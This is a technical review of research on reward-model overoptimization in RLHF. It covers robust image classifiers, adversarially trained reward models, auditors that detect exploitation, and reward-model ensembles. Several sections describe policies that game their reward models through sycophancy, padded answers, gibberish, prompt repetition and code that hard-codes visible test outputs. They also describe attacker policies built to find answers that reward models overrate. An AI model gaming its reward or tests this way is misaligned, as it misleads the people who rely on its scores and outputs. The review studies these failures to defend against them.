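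The argument also implies that labellers should reject overoptimized outputs as soon as they see them, because adversarial examples are the judge's mistakes rather than the labellers'. Some known cases fit this prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) cites experiments by Stiennon and colleagues in which optimization produced text that the reward function scored very highly but human raters scored badly.

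Other cases fit the adversarial explanation less well. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reviews earlier work and reports that most reward hacking so far has used meaningful text with superficial features that tend to earn high scores. People may like some of those features too. Labellers who prefer long, confident or agreeable answers would not reject a wrong answer for having those qualities.

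The most demanding prediction is that if a judge has no undeserved high scores for an optimizer to find, the highest-scoring output should look right to a person, however hard the optimizer searches. An output could look right and still have low true value, but one that looked like nonsense would show that the judge was not robust over the range of the search. Images are convenient for testing this because a search can start from random noise and anyone can see whether the result looks like a cat.

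## Does optimizing an image against a robust classifier give a real image?

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) used a classifier as the judge and gradient steps on the pixels as the optimizer. Optimizing against an ordinary classifier raises the class score, but the changes to the image look like noise or are invisible to people. The same method produced recognizable animals and objects when the classifier was adversarially trained.

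### How the method works

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with default settings. Santurkar and colleagues trained it adversarially on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they used a seven-step attack to search for the image with the highest loss within a distance of 3. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

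Each new picture needed its own starting point, because the same start always leads to the same result. Santurkar and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training photographs of a class, at a quarter of full resolution, and drew a random sample from it. This seed is a blur with roughly the colours and layout of the class. From the seed x₀, they searched for

x = the image x′ with the lowest loss for class y, subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

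The loss is lowest when the probability of the class is highest. The search took 60 gradient steps of length 1, and whenever a step took the image outside the ball of radius ε = 40, the algorithm moved it back to the nearest point in the ball.

A radius of 40 is about 13 times the training radius, so the search went far outside the region where training had made the classifier robust. The table shows how much each radius would change each pixel value if the search spread the change evenly over the image. The last row is for a longer search from the same paper.

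| Search | Radius | Change per pixel value (out of 255) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack during training | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Image generation | 40 | 26 | 60 |
| Longer search | 300 | 197 | 500 |

A simplified example shows why robust training can help. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.001 or -0.001. Shifting every pixel by 8 brightness steps, which people would barely notice, can add 4.7 points to the score. If the score instead depends only on a patch of 1,000 pixels with weights of 0.01, the same shift adds just 0.3 points, and adding 5 points means changing the whole patch by half the brightness range. Adversarial training penalizes the first kind of classifier much more than the second, so an optimizer working against a robust classifier has to make changes people can see.

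Researchers say that robust classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning the changes to an image that most raise a class's score look to people like features of that class. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, according to a proof cited by Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They also note that training on images with random noise makes gradients somewhat easier to interpret, but less so than adversarial training does.

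*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) supports the link. It studies attacks that try to reconstruct a network's private training images, and reports that more robust networks generally gave the attacker gradients with more recognizable structure.

### What the scores measured

Santurkar and colleagues displayed random samples rather than their best ones, and rated the images with two automatic measures. Both rely on Inception, an image classifier that had no part in generating the pictures. The Inception Score is

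exp( average over images x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where p(y | x) is the set of class probabilities that Inception gives to image x, and p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the generated images. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes it ranges from 1 to 1,000. If Inception split each image's probability evenly between four classes, and all classes came up equally often overall, the score would be 250.

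The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes Inception's internal features for both sets, fits a normal distribution to each, and measures the distance between the two distributions. With a single feature, it would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID is better. If the feature had a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs and 0.2 in the generated ones, the FID would be 0.64 even if the means were equal. A generator that kept producing the same flawless image of a dog would therefore get a poor FID.

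The comparison was with BigGAN, then one of the best image generators.

| Images | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | – | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 | 9.22 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images beat BigGAN's on the Inception Score but were much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their images being "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer from one classifier to another. An image that one network classifies with very high confidence is likely to get a confident prediction from Inception too, which raises the Inception Score. BigGAN was trained to make images that another network could not tell from real ones, which helps with FID. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the transfer was not enough for the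 robust classifier's images to beat BigGAN's on the Inception Score.

The search never used Inception, yet it produced images that Inception probably scored too highly, so one learned judge may not be a reliable check on another. Experiments that use a stronger language model to check a policy's answers run a similar risk if that model shares weaknesses with the judge the policy was optimized against.

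The poor FID also has a simpler cause. The classifier was trained to tell classes apart, not to judge whether a picture looked like a typical photograph. An image can clearly show a dog, and so deserve its high class score, but still be a strange picture of one.

### When the classifier relies on the wrong feature

The ImageNet classifier named only 45% of photographs correctly, partly because robust training costs accuracy. It could still produce recognizable images of many classes.

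The same method can turn one kind of object into another. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers on pairs such as horses and zebras, then altered a photograph of one to raise the classifier's score for the other. This mostly worked well, adding or removing features such as stripes. But one horse–zebra classifier, trained against a different set of perturbations, seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and raising its "horse" score did not turn a zebra into a believable horse.

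It is not clear why robust training would have removed this shortcut. A blue sky covers a large part of a picture, so small changes to the pixels cannot easily hide it, and it may well have predicted the right label in the training photographs. A person would still call a zebra under a blue sky a zebra, so the classifier was wrong by its labellers' standard. Santurkar and colleagues suggest training on richer data, where backgrounds are a less reliable clue, which is a different remedy from making the classifier resist larger perturbations.

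### Adding a model of what images look like

Kawar and colleagues later combined a robust classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image appears. With classifier guidance, each step also moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the requested class. They trained the classifier to be robust using attacks on images that already contained various amounts of noise.

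On ImageNet, the diffusion model had an FID of 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Most of the improvement came from guidance itself, and robustness added a little more. Survey respondents also slightly preferred the images made with the robust classifier, choosing them in 40.4% of 5,018 answers, compared with 32.4% for the ordinary classifier. The remaining answers expressed no preference.

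An ordinary classifier could do this well because the diffusion model kept pulling the image back towards pictures like its training data, much as a KL penalty restrains a policy in RLHF. Guidance made the images less varied. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 without guidance to 0.59 with the ordinary classifier and 0.56 with the robust one.

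A more robust classifier does not always produce better pictures. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023), a photo-editing method, uses a classifier trained to resist only very small perturbations, with a radius of 0.05, because a strongly robust one tended to neglect fine edges and details. It also adds several terms to keep the result close to the original photograph's style and content. Robust classifiers are still used in image generation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses one for guidance, citing Kawar and colleagues.

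The effect extends to models that connect images with text. CLIP, a widely used example, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started with a plain grey image and adjusted it so that its CLIP numbers would match those of a photograph. They got noise with ordinary CLIP, but pictures with the right content with an adversarially trained version.

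They also tested whether the models agreed with people about which of two images looked more like a third. After adversarial training, agreement rose from 85.1% to 91.1% for one model, and the other CLIP models they tested improved too. Adversarial training can therefore bring a model's similarity judgments closer to people's, at least on images like those in the test.

### What happens when the search runs further

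Santurkar and colleagues kept most of their searches within a fixed distance of the starting image, so their results do not show what a classifier's highest-scoring image looks like when there is no such limit. Their longer search comes close to testing this. It allowed a distance of 300, which is almost no limit because an all-black image and an all-white one are only 388 apart, and after 500 steps the images still resembled the target class. But this was a fairly easy test, because the search started from real photographs and the classifier had to distinguish only nine broad groups of animals.

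Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran a harsher test in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, they started from random noise and raised the score for a class until the classifier was at least 90% confident, with no limit on how far the image could change. Robust classifiers are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test photographs that they label correctly, so this search went past the scores that real images usually get.

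Most of the results still looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues wanted to know how much variety there was among the images that a classifier confidently puts in one class, and measured it by

effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, the result would be 10. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the maximum is 3,072.

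| Accuracy under attack | Effective dimensions | Appearance of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on class | Unrecognizable |
| 60% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognizable for these classes |
| 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognizable for these classes |
| Real photographs | About 10 | – |

The images that an ordinary classifier labels "cat" vary in almost every possible direction, so nearly all of them look nothing like cats. More robust classifiers accept a much narrower range of images, and optimizing for a few of their classes has begun to produce recognizable animals. Even the best classifiers still accept far more images than people would. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the gap between 80 and 10 dimensions is much larger than it looks.

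These results seem to conflict with the clear pictures that Santurkar and colleagues obtained. The starting points probably explain part of the difference, since a seed fitted to photographs already has plausible colours and shapes, while random noise has neither. The results therefore suggest that the clear pictures depended partly on the seed as well as on the robust classifier, although the two groups also trained their classifiers against different kinds of perturbation, and neither experiment isolates the effect of the seed. Starting from noise puts the search far from any training image, where a high score may no longer indicate the right label, a problem called extremal Goodhart.

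A search can also fool robust classifiers without producing noise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched only among images that BigGAN could generate, which mostly contain object-like shapes. They took two robust ImageNet classifiers at a time and looked for an image that one would confidently put in class A and the other in class B, such as a lion and a race car. The search minimized

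loss = −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The loss gets close to zero only if both classifiers are nearly certain of different answers. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 inputs to BigGAN per round and moved towards the ones that worked best. Using four classifiers, Reznik and colleagues collected 1,008 such images and asked people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

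Viewers largely agreed with each other. A viewer's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine about 86% of the time. The classifiers the search targeted matched viewers' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The match stayed near 50% even when all ten viewers gave the same answer.

The design of the experiment accounts for part of this. Two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% agreement with any viewer who picks one of their two answers. But one classifier could still have matched viewers much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who saw the images as one of the classifiers did, that classifier matched them more than 85% of the time. No classifier came close to that rate with real viewers.

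Seventeen other robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted, did better on the same images. They agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time on average, while viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not directly teach a classifier where category boundaries should lie far from natural photographs.

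This is a clear case of perturbation robustness without label robustness. The search looked for images on which two judges disagreed. A policy trained against one judge would not do that, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary optimization would find such errors. But the errors were easy to find, since the eight searches planned for each combination of classifiers and classes supplied 991 of the 1,008 images.

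Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers might come closer to human judgment if they also learned what images of each class look like. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) offers some support, reporting that networks trained both to classify images and to model them matched human perception better than networks trained for either task alone.

The image experiments support the limited claim that robustness makes the outputs a judge scores highest more meaningful to people, without making them typical or good. This carries over only partly to text, because a policy chooses discrete words rather than adjusting pixels smoothly, and it usually starts from fluent prose rather than a blurry image. People can also see at a glance whether a picture shows a dog, but they may not notice that a well-written answer is wrong.

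## Do adversarially trained reward models stop overoptimization?

Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to find bad answers that fooled the reward model, then retrained the reward model to score those answers lower. With this method, Adv-RM, training stayed stable two to three times longer, but their experiments do not rule out overoptimization returning eventually.

### Searching for answers that a reward model overrates

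Adv-RM needs two reward models, the target J₁ and a second model J₂. In the gold-model version of the experiment, the two differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. For an answer y to prompt x, the attacking policy earns

attack reward = J₁(x, y) − λJ₂(x, y), if J₁(x, y) > T(x)

and a lower reward in all other cases. T(x) is the average J₁ score of the starting policy's answers to that prompt, and Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21.5. An answer that scores 1.5 on both earns −13.5. Training therefore moves the policy towards answers that only the target rates highly.

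Under the strict test, an attack succeeds only if the target scores the answer above the starting policy's average and the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. The policy succeeded on 93% of training prompts and every test prompt. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut the training-prompt success rate to 16%, probably because the policy could then earn a high reward with answers that both models rated well but to different degrees. Without the threshold T(x), no attack succeeded.

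Bukharin and colleagues then turned the attacks into training data. They kept only the attacks on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, paired each with an above-average answer from the starting policy, and labelled the attack as the rejected answer. Nobody read the pairs, so the method depends on disagreement being a reliable sign of low quality. To check this, they measured the correlation between disagreement and gold score. It was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so disagreement barely predicted quality there. On the attacking policy's answers it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in gold score.

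Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the search stopped finding successful attacks, though a different kind of search might still have found some. Adding more pairs made the trained policies worse, which they attributed to overfitting, since the attacks are not very diverse.

They also attacked three leading reward models, using the looser test of whether the reward model and an outside judge rank two answers in opposite orders. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which answer.

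| Reward model attacked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

These are clear failures of label robustness, since people rejected most of the answers. The weaknesses also differed between models, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. The low figure for Llama 405B in the second row suggests that a language model grader can miss what people notice. However, Bukharin and colleagues counted its verdict only if it preferred the same answer whichever order the two answers appeared in, which would also lower the figure.

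### Longer training, but only slightly better answers

The real test of an adversarially trained reward model is to train an ordinary policy against it. Bukharin and colleagues did this with 8-billion-parameter Llama models and human preference data, and used two large language models and another reward model to grade the results. The policy kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. It was also more stable than policies trained against either of two ensemble baselines.

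This experiment comes close to a convincing test of the vulnerability explanation because hardening the reward model hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the ordinary reward model scored 83.29 and the hardened one 83.99. That 0.7-point difference is unlikely to explain a delay this large. So a reward model's weak spots probably contribute to overoptimization, and removing some of them helps.

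In the gold-model experiment, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best gold score the policy reached, but it mostly prevented the score from falling afterwards. This makes stopping training late less harmful, which is valuable because developers cannot track true quality during training and so rarely know exactly when to stop. A developer who did know would gain little from Adv-RM.

Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute needed for ordinary RLHF in this set-up, from 224 GPU-hours (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy) to 672. Each round requires training another policy, which acts as the attacker, and another reward model.

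The runs were also short. With ordinary reward models, the policy peaked after about 50 steps in the gold-model experiment and 80 with real data. Training for three times as many steps doesn't show what would happen after thousands.

### Are overoptimized answers adversarial?

For one baseline, Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overoptimized an ordinary policy by training it three times as long as the best-performing one, then treated its answers as attacks. These answers met the strict test on only 2.85% of training prompts and 1.34% of test prompts, which is some evidence against the view that overoptimization is an adversarial attack.

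This is about what one would expect if nothing had gone badly wrong. When scores follow a normal distribution, roughly 2.5% of them lie more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average, so some of the starting policy's own answers would be that bad too. Bukharin and colleagues report that the overoptimized policy's answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, and not necessarily worse than the starting policy's.

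The looser test gave higher rates. People counted 18% to 24% of the overoptimized policies' pairs as successful attacks on the three leading reward models. But they also counted 13% to 20% of TextFooler's synonym attacks as successful. With only about 50 pairs per method, the difference between the two could easily be chance. Some disagreement between a reward model and people is also normal when two answers are similar in quality.

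In these experiments, a policy under ordinary optimization did not often repeat the prompt or write gibberish, unlike one trained to attack the reward model. If its quality fell, the cause was probably small flaws in many answers rather than severe failures in a few.

That counts against a narrow version of the adversarial explanation, in which the policy finds glaring mistakes that any labeller would catch, but it doesn't rule out a broader version. Suppose labellers prefer answers with a few bullet points, and the reward model has learned that more bullet points are always better. A policy trained on its scores may produce forty bullet points where five would do. The answer is still usable and would fail the strict test, yet the reward model has overrated it by the labellers' own standard. A label-robust judge would not make this error, but a search for terrible answers might never find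 it.

The strict test could also miss serious overoptimization, because it compares answers with those of the starting policy, whereas overoptimization is a decline from the peak. Suppose training first raises the average gold score by one standard deviation and then loses 80% of that gain. If the spread of scores has not changed, only about 1.5% of the policy's answers will be bad enough to count, which is close to the rate that Bukharin and colleagues found.

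The gold model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which also gave high scores to gibberish in the later attacks. The proxy learned from its labels, so the two may share weaknesses, and this test would not detect answers that exploited them. Longer training can also do more damage. In simulated runs by Wolf and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell below its starting level.

Training on the attacks helps, which is a little surprising if ordinary overoptimized answers are so unlike them. The attacks may be exaggerated forms of the same errors, so that correcting the extreme cases also corrects the mild ones. Or the 1,000 strange answers marked "rejected" may teach the reward model to give low scores to anything strange. That would hold the policy near its starting point, much like a KL penalty, and would explain why training became more stable without much gain at the peak. It might also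 lower the scores of answers that are unusual but good.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method with no attacker, adding answers to other prompts as rejected answers. Bukharin and colleagues found this a strong baseline, but training with Adv-RM was still much more stable. This suggests that searching for answers the reward model overrates produces more useful training examples than borrowing answers from other prompts.

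### Errors that both reward models share

The search in Adv-RM cannot find bad answers that both reward models score highly, because the attack reward subtracts several times the second model's score and so steers the search away from them. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share the labellers' biases, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss the resulting errors.

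Beigi and colleagues tested Adv-RM on problems where this should matter. Their own method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, relies on an Auditor instead of on disagreement. The Hacker that tries to evade the Auditor earns

J + λ log A

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. With λ = 0.5, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05, and one at 25% loses 0.69. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker from writing nonsense.

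Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the Auditor must not treat all of them as cheating. Beigi and colleagues gave each one a suspicion score

S = (1 − C) × G

and used those with high scores as examples of exploitation. G is the amount by which the answer outscores the one labellers preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction, within the reward model's activations, as the preferred answer does. An answer with G = 3 and C = 0.2 gets a suspicion score of 2.4, while one with the same G and C = 0.9 gets only 0.3. In other words, an answer is suspicious if it earns a very high reward for something other than what made the labellers' choice better.

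Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and ran ordinary RLHF with it, to separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the Auditor. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing the visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding their outputs. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify which programs did this.

| Measure | Starting policy | Ordinary PPO | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | With Auditor |
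|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in code gaming, while the Auditor prevented 93% and 73%. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to biases shared by Adv-RM's two reward models, which both tend to overrate sycophantic answers because those answers look normal. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and they ran Adv-RM as a competitor to their own method. On all three measures, Adv-RM still did better than averaging several reward models, so the shared errors reduced its benefit but did not eliminate it.

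Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all of which had high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups nearly equal average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor, which used only that model's activations, gave the genuine answers an average of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. The activations contained the information needed to tell the groups apart, but the reward model's final score did not reflect it. A better judge could therefore correct at least some overoptimization without a larger network.

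However, the Auditor works best on the kinds of cheating it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padded summaries, and vice versa. Detection transferred much less well to or from code gaming, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Cheating spread more easily than detection did. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

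Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor before the final policy starts training, which weakens the contrast. The reward model and Auditor together form one fixed judge, and a long enough search might find its weak spots too. They respond that the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, which is a harder test than ordinary RLHF. In their runs, true performance stayed level or kept improving, but exploitation had not stopped, with code gaming still at 18.4%, nearly five times the starting rate.

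### Training against edits

Tamber and colleagues took a more traditional route. They trained reward models to resist small edits to an answer, using several kinds of attack at once. These included typos and swapped words, token replacements chosen with the help of gradients, unrelated sentences inserted into the text, and small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. For most of these they added a penalty to the training loss:

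penalty = w × max(0, J(x, y′) − J(x, y))²

Here y′ is the edited version of answer y, and w sets the strength of the training. An edit that raises the score by 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25w, and an edit that lowers the score gets no penalty. This is a sensible rule for typos and irrelevant sentences, which should never make an answer better.

They then edited each answer labellers had rejected until it outscored the answer labellers had chosen, or until they reached 512 steps. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

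| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 63.3% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 62.7% |
| Combined attacks | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 62.9% |

Combined training made the first two attacks roughly three times as long and stopped about a third of them. It did little against swaps of plausible words, which the training did not include. Some of those swaps may have deserved their higher scores because they turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even so, the pattern resembles that of image classifiers, where adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks used in training.

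Adversarial training of the reward model improved RLHF results slightly. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against the reward models and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting answers on about 1,800 prompts. The judge preferred the policy trained with the strongest combined reward model to the untuned model in 57.7% of comparisons and preferred the untuned model in 37.3%. With an ordinary reward model, the split was 55.5% to 39.2%. In a direct comparison of the two trained policies, the one trained with the robust reward model won 46.5% to 42.5%, with the rest ties. Doubling the KL penalty widened the margin to 45.8% against 38.9%.

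The policies trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to the starting model, with a lower KL divergence per token. They gave slightly better answers despite changing less, which is consistent with less exploitation of the judge. However, Tamber and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track an independent measure of quality during training, so their results do not show that overoptimization came later or disappeared.

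The strongest combined reward model trained a better policy than the ordinary one, even though it had a higher loss on held-out comparisons and so was worse at predicting ordinary preferences. This supports a separate role for robustness, because accuracy cannot explain the better policy but resistance to edits might.

### Stable scores without an attacker

Some methods, such as Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training, try to make scores more reliable without searching for the judge's weak spots. On Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench where answers differ subtly, transforming the text lowered their reward model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 points for an ordinary one. But the training also reduced accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6% to 66.4%, and on safety questions the trained model was less accurate than the ordinary one both before and after the transformations.

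Wu and colleagues report that training on paraphrases also helped with very different changes, such as typos. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, however, paraphrase training gave little protection. Wu and colleagues used fixed changes that did not depend on the reward model, and said they would expect attacks learned for a particular model to do more damage. Tamber and colleagues ran attacks of that sort, and in RLHF the policy also adapts to its particular judge.

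Wu and colleagues tested three language models that grade by generating a verdict and found drops in accuracy similar to those of ordinary reward models. Adversarial training is easier for such graders when a program can check the answers. Bukharin and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Kirchner and colleagues that trains a verifier adversarially, but only for tasks where a rule can confirm the result, such as grade-school mathematics.

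RRM addresses a different weakness. In the data Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model could do better than chance by measuring length and ignoring the prompt. They therefore added comparisons that use answers to other prompts. An answer written for the prompt always beats one written for a different prompt, and two off-topic answers count as a tie. If many preferred answers contain bold type, for example, those answers often lose in the added comparisons because they are off-topic, so bold type stops predicting the winner.

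Liu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added it to some of the candidates in best-of-n sampling. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

RRM also chose better answers. When it picked from 64 candidates, its win rate against GPT-4 was 62.8%, compared with 40.5% for an ordinary reward model, after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. Without the correction, the gap was much smaller (63.0% against 57.6%). RRM's answers were about 40% shorter, so much of its advantage comes from removing padding. RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2% overall but fell by 4 points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested RRM only with best-of-n and direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, so the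 evidence on longer reinforcement learning comes from Bukharin and colleagues.

RRM assumes that features unrelated to the prompt should not count. If labellers prefer longer answers, a judge that ignores length will predict their choices less well. Its scores may still be closer to true value, but only if the designers are right that length does not matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes this choice more explicit. It requires a person or model to correctly divide an answer's features into those that cause quality and those that merely accompany it, then uses language models to generate training answers that separate the two.

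In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) change the training loss but not the data. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, which encourages increasingly extreme scores. Hong and colleagues trace overoptimization mainly to excessive variation in the size of the reward model's internal activations, and add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. The penalty discourages extreme scores on unfamiliar answers, but it provides no information about which of those answers are good.

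*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes another approach, feeding the policy's activations to the reward model so that scores can adapt as the policy changes during training. It gives the example of a reward model that had learned to favour answers containing apologies, which a policy could exploit for as long as the scores stayed fixed. Information about changes in the policy could help the reward model detect this, but it would still need evidence that the apologies don't improve the answers.

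The methods differ in what they train the judge to do, and therefore in which sense of robustness they could provide.

| Method | What training asks of the score | Sense of robustness | Optimization used to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Low scores for bad answers found by a trained attacker | Label robustness, with a second reward model standing in for labellers | RL, for up to three times the usual length |
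| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Less reward when activations suggest cheating | Partly value robustness, because checks against the truth select the good examples | RL on three tasks |
| Combined attacks (Tamber and colleagues) | No increase under harmful or irrelevant edits | Perturbation robustness | RL, compared at the end |
| Paraphrase training (Wu and colleagues) | No change under paraphrase | Perturbation robustness | Best-of-64, and training on the chosen answers |
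| RRM | Off-topic answers lose or tie | Label robustness for off-topic answers, with labels set by a rule | Best-of-64 and direct preference optimization; later RL |
| Zero-sum penalty (Hong and colleagues) | No extreme scores | None directly; it aims at better generalization | RLHF |

Adversarial Reward Auditing comes closest to true value, but Beigi and colleagues warn that it may not catch failures that come from the preference data. For open-ended questions with no independent measure of the truth, an attacker can only show developers which answers the judge rates higher than another judge or people do.

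## Do ensembles and pessimistic scores make a judge robust?

Adv-RM uses a second reward model to find answers that the first one overrates. An ensemble instead combines the scores of several models into a single reward for the policy. Both need the models to make different mistakes. Developers can also train a single model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, which avoids this requirement but may penalize good answers too.

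### How to combine the scores

Suppose a developer trains K reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models will give similar scores to familiar answers, because they were all trained on comparisons between answers like those. Training constrains their scores much less on answers unlike any in the training set, so those scores can depend on accidents such as the order of the examples. Disagreement between the models about an answer is therefore a sign that the training data did little to determine its score.

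Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores J₁ to J_K:

mean: (J₁ + … + J_K) / K

minimum: the lowest of J₁, …, J_K

penalized mean: mean − λ × (variance of J₁, …, J_K)

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used a similar penalty but subtracted the standard deviation. The table gives a made-up example with five models.

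| Answer | Five scores | True value | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and decent | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Bad, fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, fools all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the policy could choose only between the first two answers, training on the mean would make it prefer the bad one. The other two rules would prevent this, but none of the three helps with the third answer.

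Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on the same scale. Bradley–Terry training lets each model add an arbitrary constant to all its scores, and if these constants are far apart, the minimum always comes from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

### Two experiments from 2023

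Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With clean labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores about 30% higher than the single-model average. With noisy labels, their scores were up to about 75% higher. There was no overoptimization with the minimum or the penalized mean, but there was with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

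PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it throughout the 3,000 training steps, with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

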